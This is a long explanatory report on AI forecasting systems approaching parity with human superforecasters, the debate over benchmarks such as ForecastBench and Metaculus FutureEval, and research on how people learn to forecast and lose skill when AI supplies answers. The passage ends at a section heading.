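# Keeping human forecasting and research judgment when AI forecasts better than people

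## How good AI forecasters are, and why human skill might still matter

Judgmental forecasting means weighing evidence to put a probability on a future event when no ready formula exists. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by September. Governments and companies make such judgments all the time, but mostly in words too vague to check later. A forecasting tournament makes them checkable. The organisers write questions with a deadline and exact rules for settling the outcome, the entrants state probabilities, and the organisers use a scoring rule to rank them once the outcomes are known.

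Much of the field goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting verifiable predictions from political and economic experts in the 1980s and found them barely better than chance (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). His later work described a small group who did much better. A superforecaster is a person selected for a top record in forecasting tournaments, originally those of the Good Judgment Project, a research programme Tetlock helped lead. The company Good Judgment now sells superforecasters' work. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has its own Pro Forecasters, chosen for their records and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

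AI systems now enter the same forecasting contests as people, and the best systems roughly match the best human forecasters. This raises the practical question of whether people who can ask an AI for a probability should still learn and maintain the ability to estimate one themselves.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a rate cut, which happens, and a 30% chance to a government falling before summer, which does not. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.3, their squares are 0.04 and 0.09, and the average is 0.065. If the government had fallen, the second gap would have been 0.7, its square 0.49, and the average 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering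 50% to every question.

Because the Brier score squares the error, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but states q, their expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the stated number, and it is zero when q equals p. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event, which is why excellent forecasters still have Brier scores above zero and why a single outcome can't show which of two forecasters is better.

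The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, the best-known test of AI forecasting. Its questions are about future events, so no model can have seen the answers in its training data, as the research group Epoch AI points out. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions, taken from platforms where people bet or forecast in public.

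Since March 2026 the project has reported results on a scale it calls the Brier Index, which subtracts the square root of the Brier score from 1 and multiplies the result by 100. Perfect forecasts score 100, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The forecaster above with a Brier score of 0.065 would get about 74.5. In Harford's account from the autumn of 2026, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) with no special tuning scored a little over 61, and all four of these scores are closer to 50 than to 100.

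### Where the contest stands

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters had a modest lead over GPT-4.5, the best model tested. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits a question into sub-questions, searches for current information and filters it, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning before it produces a final forecast.

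The statistical evidence for parity is modest. The Institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All are well above 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting equality, but failing to reject equality does not demonstrate it. The Institute reads the results as evidence of parity more than of AI superiority. AI systems look stronger on dataset questions, which favour forecasters that can search tables without tiring, and 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for those questions. On market questions, which more often depend on one-off events, Cassi's system was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

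The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. The Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but in mid-October Harford said the new forecasts were still being gathered. In November the blogger Scott Alexander still cited the July announcement as the evidence for parity in a survey of the field.

Metaculus runs a more direct test called FutureEval, a series in which people and AI "bots" answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson's *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) compares ten Pro forecasters with ten bots on 99 questions about events in early 2026. Metaculus picked the bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so that luck on these 99 could not affect which bots were chosen. It hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, then combined each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median.

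The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the true outcome to the Pros' probability for it. Zero means a draw, and a negative score means the Pros did better. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, in relative terms, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear lead for the Pros? |
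|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The Summer figure comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. The gap is 0.26 points, and scores vary so much from question to question that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

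People look better in the individual rankings than in the team comparison. In Spring, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot, though that number had fallen to four by Summer. The set-up may explain part of the difference between the team and individual results. The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, so each Pro's score partly reflects the group's work. The bots forecast alone, but they did so in the last hour and a half of the Pros' window, when the most recent news was available.

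The Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal tournament that anyone can enter, is an even looser test. Alexander reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people took first and second place in the Spring 2026 Cup and a system from the start-up Preseen took third. On 20 August, with the Summer Cup still running, a bot named laertes led with about 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588, and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, with results good enough that the bots can't be dismissed but conditions too loose to prove they are equal to people. The Fall Cup closes on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

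An off-the-shelf model does less well. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* tracks bots that combine a standard model with a simple prompt and a news search. The best of these bots placed 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the Spring Cup. Among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it also placed 33rd, a little below the middle.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment responded to the July announcement within days. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute compared improving machines with superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024, working largely alone and with little updating. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their numbers, and the Good Judgment Project's randomised trials found that teams beat individuals. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its objection describes ForecastBench accurately. Good Judgment's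 *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many AI attempts compete against that one human baseline, and the rank of the best of many attempts is always partly due to luck.

The human benchmark is a snapshot, but it is a median over 39 people, which removes some individual error even without discussion. The Metaculus comparison also avoids most of the faults that Good Judgment lists, because its Pros were current, answered identical questions and could talk to each other. In July, Good Judgment could still cite those Pros as leading "by a large margin" in every season, but it no longer could after Wilson published the Spring analysis on 2 September. Good Judgment can still make the narrower objection that the Pros are not its own teams and that FutureEval's questions all settle within months.

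A second criticism is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench's market questions include the source platform's price from ten days before forecasts are due, and a system could score fairly well by submitting that price as its forecast. The Institute itself had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, covers 423,396 resolved market forecasts and calculates that submitting the displayed price unchanged would score 70.93 on the Brier Index as of 11 August 2026. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6.

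The charge holds for most of the field. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they were shown. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Cassi's result is harder to explain this way. It might have looked up a more recent price, but even the price on the due date would have scored only 72.26. Cassi and the superforecasters each beat the displayed price when tested individually (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), and testing them individually is fair because other people had already named them as the entries to watch. Neither result is significant after correcting for all 527 tests. The human forecasters had the prices too, and one superforecaster wrote, in explaining a forecast, that a market price of 36% was about right.

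Dominus also found that comparing leaderboards across time can mislead. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, their published score had dropped 4.7 points, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. The score fell because the pool of questions had become harder and the index rescales everyone's score to the pool.

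Good Judgment's best outside evidence for its superforecasters is a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve decisions. The superforecasters beat the market, while the AI system matched it and openly relied on market trackers in its written reasoning. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters stayed at 100% for a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90%. This is the kind of independence one would want from a human expert. But the Fed meets eight times a year, so a test that starts in November 2024 covers little more than a dozen decisions. On most of those, the scores of a confident forecaster and a cautious one differ by a few thousandths of a Brier point.

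In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts comes from the unpredictability of events, which leaves little room to improve on a good human forecaster. Read literally, the prediction still holds, since no system has shown a statistically clear lead over trained people in these contests, but it looks less secure than it did. The bot team made up nearly 20 points on the Pros between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and nothing in either contest suggests that AI forecasting has permanently stopped improving at the human level.

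### What it means to lose the skill

None of these contests measured what happens to a person who forecasts with AI and then has to forecast without it. Assisted performance is how well a person forecasts with AI help, and unaided performance is how well the same person forecasts without it, usually after having had it. The two can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, an analyst has a Brier score of 0.16 before AI tools arrive and 0.11 with them (lower is better). A year later the tools go down for a month, and the analyst scores 0.19.

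That rise from 0.16 to 0.19 is deskilling, a fall in the unaided performance of someone who already had the skill. A newcomer who has used AI from the first day has no earlier skill to lose, but may still end up worse off. If a year of ordinary practice would have brought the newcomer's unaided score to 0.17, and a year with AI leaves it at 0.21, the newcomer has failed to acquire skill that practice without AI would have built. Researchers can measure deskilling by comparing a person's unaided scores with their own earlier ones, but to detect failure to acquire skill they need a comparison group of similar learners who practised without AI.

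The distinction also makes the contests harder to interpret. De Neufville says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If Metaculus's Pros do so, their 2026 scores partly reflect AI assistance, and we don't know how well they would do without it.

### Reasons to keep it

People still need to notice when an AI forecast is wrong. De Neufville lists several faults in current systems, including misapplied probability, overconfidence, missed connections and an inability to read some web pages. Bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey named misreading the resolution criteria (the rules that settle a question) as a cause of catastrophic misses. A reader with no feel for base rates (how often events of a given kind happen) will struggle to catch such errors. That reader is likely to over-rely on AI, following its advice when it is wrong and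 their own judgment, or a check, would have been right. But checking helps only if the checker's corrections are right more often than not, and a person who forecasts much worse than the system will do harm by stepping in often. This argument therefore gives far more reason to keep a few people very good at forecasting than to keep everybody fairly good, except at simple checks such as comparing the forecast with the resolution criteria.

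The tests cover a narrow range of questions, and people making decisions often need answers to questions outside it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports conversations with Forecasting Research Institute researchers about conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. About a year earlier, the Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The researchers thought the systems still fell short of top superforecasters, and would not guess how they compared with an average smart person.

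Causal questions are even harder. A bad economy may be more likely after an opposition victory simply because bad times help oppositions win, so a voter can't infer the effect of electing the opposition from the conditional probability, even if it is accurate. Many causal questions also never resolve. If a parliament rejects a bill, nobody observes what the bill would have done. Without an outcome, the forecast can't be given a Brier score, and users have to judge it by its reasoning. The Institute is trying to get around this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows.

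People don't necessarily forecast well where AI is untested. Top human and AI forecasters have been wrong together about the progress of AI itself. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that within the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. AI did solve one in that time.

Choosing what to forecast is a skill of its own. Good Judgment collects its topics from people with decisions to make, and complains that ForecastBench's questions are remote from such concerns. De Neufville argues that people can seldom decide what to do from a probability alone; they also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it less so. Working out which uncertainties matter to a decision takes knowledge of that decision, and practice at forecasting presumably teaches people which questions have useful answers. This advantage may not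 last either, since Good Judgment already uses AI to help write its questions.

The simplest reason to keep human forecasting skill is as a fallback when AI services fail. Bots in the Metaculus tournament missed questions because a provider was down or a response came back garbled. An AI company may also change its model, raise its price or have an interest in the outcome. On the last danger, Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that whoever controls a trusted prediction can use it to shape what people do. An organisation whose staff can still forecast decently can check the AI's forecast against their own. It can also average the two, which may beat either alone if they err on different questions.

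Harford's own argument is more about the value of making a forecast than about the resulting number. Someone who has a language model write an essay misses the thinking involved in writing it, and much the same is true of a forecast. In a scenario exercise, experts and decision-makers think together in a structured way about what might happen, and they leave understanding their situation better even if all their probabilities were mediocre. Harford also cites Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Buying a forecast won't provide these benefits. Experiments are needed to establish how large they are and whether a person who reads and questions an AI's reasoning also gets some of them.

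### The case for letting it go

Practising forecasting takes a lot of time because people improve by making many forecasts and waiting for the results. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Alexander estimates that a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks for one problem. An analyst who spends Fridays forecasting by hand to stay in practice could have used that time to put dozens of questions to a system at least as accurate. Most organisations would otherwise rely on a vague sentence in a memo, not a superforecaster, so an AI forecast is a clear improvement for them.

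People have also given up many skills to better tools and hardly missed them. Few engineers can use a slide rule, few drivers could cross a strange city with a paper map, and almost nobody extracts square roots by hand. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for letting a tool do mental work that a person would otherwise do. It is usually sensible because it frees people to work on things the tool cannot do. Even where a fallback matters, a few trained people may be enough. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015 out of concern about attacks on satellite positioning, but ordinary drivers have not had to learn it.

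Errors are harder to detect in forecasting than in these cases. A driver notices a wrong turn within minutes, and anyone can check a square root by multiplying. But a forecast of 70% is compatible with either outcome, so it takes a long run of questions to tell whether a system is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Metaculus used two teams of ten and 99 questions to estimate a gap, and the margin of error, nearly four points either way, was still three times the size of the gap. An office that asks an AI forecaster forty questions a year would have little chance of noticing a moderate decline in its accuracy from the scores alone.

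That is a reason to keep some skilled people working with the AI, or else to have a good public scoreboard of forecasting accuracy, which may be cheaper. The case for letting most people drop the skill is already strong for routine, short-run questions like those in these tournaments. It is much weaker for people who decide what to ask, or who have to act on questions that no tournament can score. How much practice they would need depends on how fast the skill fades and whether it develops at all in someone who has always been given the answer.

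## How people learn to forecast

People learn to forecast by making a judgment, waiting for the outcome and working out what they got wrong. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Its volunteers worked without language models, so the results are direct evidence about human forecasting skill, but we can only infer from them how AI affects that skill.

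### The learning loop

In September 2011, the tournament's organizers asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. A forecaster first defines the question by checking which waters, forces and deaths count. The forecaster then finds the base rate, which is roughly 20% for a four-month period, adjusts it for anything unusual about the present case, such as a new dispute over fishing grounds, and states a probability.

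The forecaster then updates the estimate as time passes and news arrives. If the risk is spread evenly over four months and nothing happens, a 20% chance falls to about 5% when one month is left, though fresh news may push it up again. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster reviews the score and asks whether a miss came from a bad base rate, a misreading of the news or bad luck.

On 11 December a Chinese fisherman, caught working illegally in South Korean waters, stabbed a coastguard officer to death, which resolved a forecasting tournament question as "yes". Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that trained teams got an average Brier score of 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.655 of untrained individuals. Steady forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have earned those scores, though presumably nobody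 in either group had foreseen a stabbing. (The project's own scores ran from 0 to 2 because it added the errors on "yes" and "no". Scores here and below are halved to match the 0-to-1 scale.)

A person who asks an AI for a probability skips the middle of this loop. The AI finds the base rate, adjusts it and produces the number, and it can repeat the work every morning. People still have to decide what to ask. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning forecasting bots. In the tournament they had entered, human experts wrote the questions and the rules for settling them. People also still learn the outcome, but the score now measures the AI's accuracy. Users who never recorded their own estimates can't find out how far off they would have been.

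The bot builders do get feedback, by changing the system and looking at the results. But they found it hard to tell how well their bots were doing, tested them piecemeal, and often added complexity that did not help. They practise evaluating a forecaster, which is useful but is a different skill from judging events.

### Why one outcome teaches so little

Suppose two colleagues estimate the chance of a coup, one at 10% and the other at 20%, and no coup happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.04, where lower is better. The lower forecast always scores better when the event doesn't happen. But if the true chance was 20%, the colleague who said 20% was exactly right and would still get the worse score four times in five.

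It takes many questions to show which of two forecasters is better. If every event on a long list has a 20% chance, the expected score, where lower is better, is 0.17 for someone who always says 10% and 0.16 for someone who always says 20%. That advantage of 0.01 is small compared with the differences on single questions, where the 20% forecaster does either 0.03 worse or 0.17 better. After ten independent questions, the better forecaster is ahead only about 62% of the time. The expected lead reaches twice its standard error, the usual measure of how much an average varies by chance, only after roughly 250 questions.

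Few people get that much feedback quickly. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) followed 743 committed forecasters who attempted an average of 121 questions over two years. At that pace, 250 questions take more than four years. The questions stayed open for an average of 109 days, so a forecaster who picked up a bad habit in January might not see its effects until April, when they would be mixed with the effects of luck.

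The same paper cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who say that people can develop a skill only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and they have opportunities to practise. The tournament gave forecasters practice, and the project recalculated their scores whenever a question closed. Intelligence analysts often lack such feedback because many of their forecasts are too vague to score.

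Even professionals are tempted to read too much into a single forecast. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders shifted towards betting that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment says its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. The company presents this as discipline against overreacting to news. It may have been, but a stubborn forecaster would have got the same result.

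### What training and teams added

The Good Judgment Project dealt with the noise by randomly assigning large numbers of people to different conditions. In the first year, 1,593 people were split among nine conditions, each combining one type of training (probability, scenario-building or none) with one way of working (alone, alone but able to see the crowd's forecasts, or in a team of up to 25 who shared articles and argued online). The training took about 45 minutes. In the probability version, people learned to look for base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

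The second year had 943 people and a simpler design, in which forecasters either received probability training or didn't, and worked either in teams or alone. The project also put the 60 best performers from the first year, called superforecasters, into five elite teams of twelve. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions that were open at least a month.

| Condition | Forecasts in first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
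|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training lowered solo forecasters' error scores by about 8% throughout, and teamwork lowered them by more. Trained teams started slightly behind untrained teams and finished level with them, so the two benefits did not simply add up. Both effects remained after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for how late and how often people made forecasts.

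The project repeated the training experiment until 2015. Among people working alone (97 to 205 per group), those trained in probability beat the controls every year, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. The absolute gains were modest. Controls scored 0.21 and trainees 0.19 in the first year, and 0.17 and 0.16 in the third, where lower scores are better. The gains lasted through seasons of about nine months, though trainees could reopen the material at any time, at least in the early years.

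In the final year of the Good Judgment Project, trained forecasters could tag each written explanation with the principle they had used. Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that only comparison classes, the project's term for finding a base rate in similar past cases, were associated with significantly better forecasts. That makes finding a base rate the most promising step to teach. But the finding is a correlation, and people may use a comparison class mostly when a good one is available, which would also make the question easier.

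### Practice, or just more work?

Experience alone improved forecasts surprisingly little. In the second year, untrained people returning from the first season averaged 0.195, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year, the untrained returners did worse than the newcomers, 0.18 against 0.165. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the returners, because the project had moved its best people to the elite teams and some of the third year's newcomers had already forecast for rival teams. Still, the returners should have had some advantage if a season of scored forecasting reliably built much skill.

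People who made more forecasts per question tended to score better. The project's researchers called this "targeted practice." In the first and third years, part of the benefit of training appeared to come from trained people doing more targeted practice, but that link was not statistically significant in the second and fourth years.

Updating a forecast often may not count as practice. Someone who revisits a question every week has fresher news than someone who answers once, and will score better even without learning anything that helps on the next question. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) tested something close to this with 515 forecasters who worked alone on 481 questions. Frequent updaters' last forecasts were clearly better than other people's, but their first forecasts were not. If frequent updating had built a general skill, their first forecasts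 should have been better too.

Forecasters who updated in small steps were more accurate, mostly because they had started closer to the truth and had less to correct. Copying the small steps would not help a learner much. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with larger or smaller updates, the best change was to make the updates 20–30% larger, which improved scores by only 0.3%.

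This changes what people might lose by using AI forecasts. Much of the gain from updating seems to come from the work of following the news, which an AI can take over without obviously weakening anyone's judgment. Choosing a base rate and deciding how far to move from it to make a first estimate looks much more like a skill, and people hand over that step too when they ask an AI for a probability.

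### How much of the lead was talent

Superforecasters had a real and lasting lead over other forecasters. Mellers and colleagues (2015) picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, and the two groups stayed an average of 0.54 standard deviations apart over the rest of the two years. Kokotajlo reports that accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. The name "superforecaster" still makes the group sound more distinct than it was. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) objects that two percent of forecasters will always be in the top two percent, and that nothing in the data suggests a natural break there.

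Lasting differences in accuracy needn't be inborn. The same 2015 paper compared how well different kinds of information predicted accuracy, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together reached 0.31, which, when squared, means they accounted for about 10% of the differences between people. Training and teamwork reached 0.34 (about 12%), updating and time spent thinking 0.54 (about 29%), and everything combined 0.64 (about 41%). These shares overlap, so adding them up can't show how much is due to talent and how much to learning.

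The effort people put into forecasting seems to depend partly on a habit, or an amount of free time, that they bring with them. Atanasov and colleagues randomly divided each person's questions into two halves and found a correlation of 0.98 between how often people updated their forecasts in one half and in the other. But practice may help people catch up with those who reason best. Scores on a standard reasoning test predicted accuracy about half as strongly on the last 50 questions as on the first 50.

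The best evidence that selection doesn't fully explain the superforecasters' lead comes from people near the cut-off. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) compared forecasters who narrowly earned an invitation to an elite team with those who narrowly missed one. Luck largely decides who falls on which side of the cut-off, so a later gap between the two groups should come from the invitation. The invitation improved accuracy in the following year by 0.265 standard deviations (standard error 0.035). Elite teams also received training, but training improved accuracy by only about 0.15 on a similar scale in the same year, and some of the people who missed out had been trained as well.

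The invitation brought able colleagues, a flow of information and a flattering title, and the study can't separate their effects. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. But they already scored 0.125 against 0.20 for trained teams in their first-week forecasts, before they had much time to revise, so ability and early discussion must explain most of that gap. Superforecasters were also scored while they had their teammates' help, so the result resembles performance with AI assistance and doesn't show how much of their accuracy they would have kept on their own.

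Individual stories suggest that people can learn to forecast, but they don't prove it. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* describes Warren Hatch, who noticed that the better members of his team had left for the elite groups and began to imitate them. He explained his forecasts in comments and revised them as news came in, and after a couple of months, he says, "it clicked". The project invited him to join the superforecasters in the second year. He may have learned a lot, or he may already have been a strong forecaster who hadn't been trying very hard.

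An organisation that wants good forecasters should therefore test many people, then give the best of them training, a team and time. These results give little reason to expect that years of routine forecasting will turn an average analyst into a superforecaster. They also suggest that if an organisation leaves all forecasts to AI and nobody records their own estimates, it will also lose its way of finding out who forecasts well.

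### Why a decline is hard to notice

Noisy feedback makes a loss of skill as hard to notice as a gain. The untrained solo forecasters had average scores of 0.21, 0.195, 0.17 and 0.19 in the project's four years. The questions and some of the forecasters changed each year. The difference of 0.04 between the best and worst years is larger than the benefit of training in any year. A forecaster who lost everything they had learned in training could still see their score improve if the questions were easier.

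The project could detect small effects because hundreds of people answered the same questions and it scored each person against the others. An analyst working alone has no such comparison. If the analyst also submits the AI's forecasts, the scores will stay good as long as those forecasts are good, even if the analyst's own judgment gets worse.

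## What happens to learners when AI supplies the answer

Finding out whether that analyst's own judgment has got worse requires testing the analyst without the AI. Researchers have run such tests on people doing logic puzzles, school mathematics, programming and fake news detection. None of these tasks is forecasting, so the results apply to forecasting only as far as the tasks resemble it.

Learners gain much of their skill by making mistakes and correcting them, which is slow and lowers the day's score. An AI that supplies the answer raises the score by removing that work. Cognitive offloading does little harm when the person will always have the tool, but it seriously harms learning when the offloaded work was how the person practiced.

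### Taking the help away

The cleanest test has three phases. Everyone first works unaided, then some people get AI help while others do not, and finally everyone works unaided again. The change from the first phase to the last shows how much each person improved, and comparing the groups shows how the help affected that improvement.

The middle phase can't show by itself how much people have learned, because someone who argues with the AI's answers and someone who copies them can get the same assisted score but differ widely in what they could do alone. Psychologists have long distinguished performance during practice from lasting learning, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data now collected on AI use show far more about how people use existing skills than about whether they are building new ones.

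Wu, Belem and colleagues ran the three-phase test with 124 university graduates in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). Each puzzle gave five rules that together determined the order of six objects. Players had two attempts. After the first, they learned how many objects were in the right place but not which ones, and at the end they saw the solution. The unaided phases lasted about eight minutes each, and the middle phase lasted twenty.

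In the middle phase, 42 people had no help. The others could press a button to reveal the correct place of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and 43 of the people with the button lost 0.1 points each time they used it, while the other 39 lost 0.18. The "AI" was a simulation that always gave the right answer, so bad advice can't explain the results.

Wu and colleagues measured speed and accuracy together as the number of objects placed correctly per minute. Between the first and last phases, this rose by 1.95 for people without help, 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. This order is consistent with help displacing practice, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help is significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test, which can detect only harm. The usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.2.

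Accuracy in the final phase was practically the same in all three groups (p = 0.91), so any harm was to speed. People who could ask for cheap help earlier took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had no help. But people who could ask for expensive help were the fastest, at 87 seconds, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of more help leading to less skill. The experiment may also have understated the effect of using help, because 33 of the 82 people who could ask for it never did.

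Scores achieved with AI help slightly overstated later ability. When Wu and colleagues predicted everyone's final speed from their speed in the middle phase, the predictions were 0.22 objects per minute too high for people who had used the AI and 0.15 too low for those who hadn't. The two groups' actual final speeds averaged 3.42 and 3.86.

How long people thought before asking for help predicted their improvement better than how often they asked. The researchers calculated the share of each person's time on a puzzle that passed before the first request, which was 100% if the person never asked. In their statistical model, a person whose share was one standard deviation higher gained an extra 0.125 on an ability scale where the average gain was 0.67. The estimated effect of the number of requests was close to zero (0.0004).

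This result is suggestive at best. The 95% interval for time spent reasoning alone runs from 0.002 to 0.246, and it includes zero after controlling for which group people were in. Nobody was told to think for longer, so the link may arise because people who enjoy puzzles both think longer and learn faster. If thinking for longer does improve learning, a forecaster could consult an AI on every question and still learn, provided they worked on the question first.

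### Copying answers and missing mistakes

A school experiment gives much stronger evidence of harm. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), who are not the team behind ForecastBench, ran it with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey and reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Their working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam with very similar ones.

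The researchers randomly assigned classes to three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions. These included the correct solution and common mistakes, and required the model to ask for the pupil's own work first, then give hints but never the full solution.

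The table gives scores out of 100, calculated by adding the estimated effect of each tool to the average score of pupils without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The hints and teachers' notes in GPT Tutor prevented nearly all of that harm. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its pupils did only about as well in the exam as those without AI.

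Pupils seem to have copied GPT Base's answers without following the method, right or wrong, and a more accurate model would not obviously solve that problem. They most often just asked for the answer, and its arithmetic slips, which they should have been able to catch, lowered their practice scores about as much as its errors in reasoning did. Pupils could instead have learned wrong methods from GPT Base, which answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but its errors in reasoning did not clearly lower their scores on the matching exam problems.

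The pupils misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't. Forecasters, who have no same-day exam, would presumably find this effect even harder to judge.

Learners who copy an AI's answer also miss the chance to make their own mistakes and learn from them. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. They all then took a quiz without AI.

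The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). They were not clearly faster (p = 0.39), partly because some spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, but four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.

The median programmer with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the median programmer without it. People without AI made many more of the errors that come from misunderstanding how Trio works, and the two groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin conclude that running into errors and fixing them probably built that skill. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the number of errors separately from access to AI.

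People used the assistant in very different ways. The four who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two people had the AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. Spending longer did not guarantee learning. The four who repeatedly asked the AI to check or repair their code took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference.

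These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the percentages don't show which method works best. The overall gap between people with and without AI is better evidence, because people were assigned to those groups at random. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years of experience, so even people who are good at a job can fail to learn a new part of it. An experienced political forecaster who starts forecasting epidemics is in much the same position.

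### Giving up sooner
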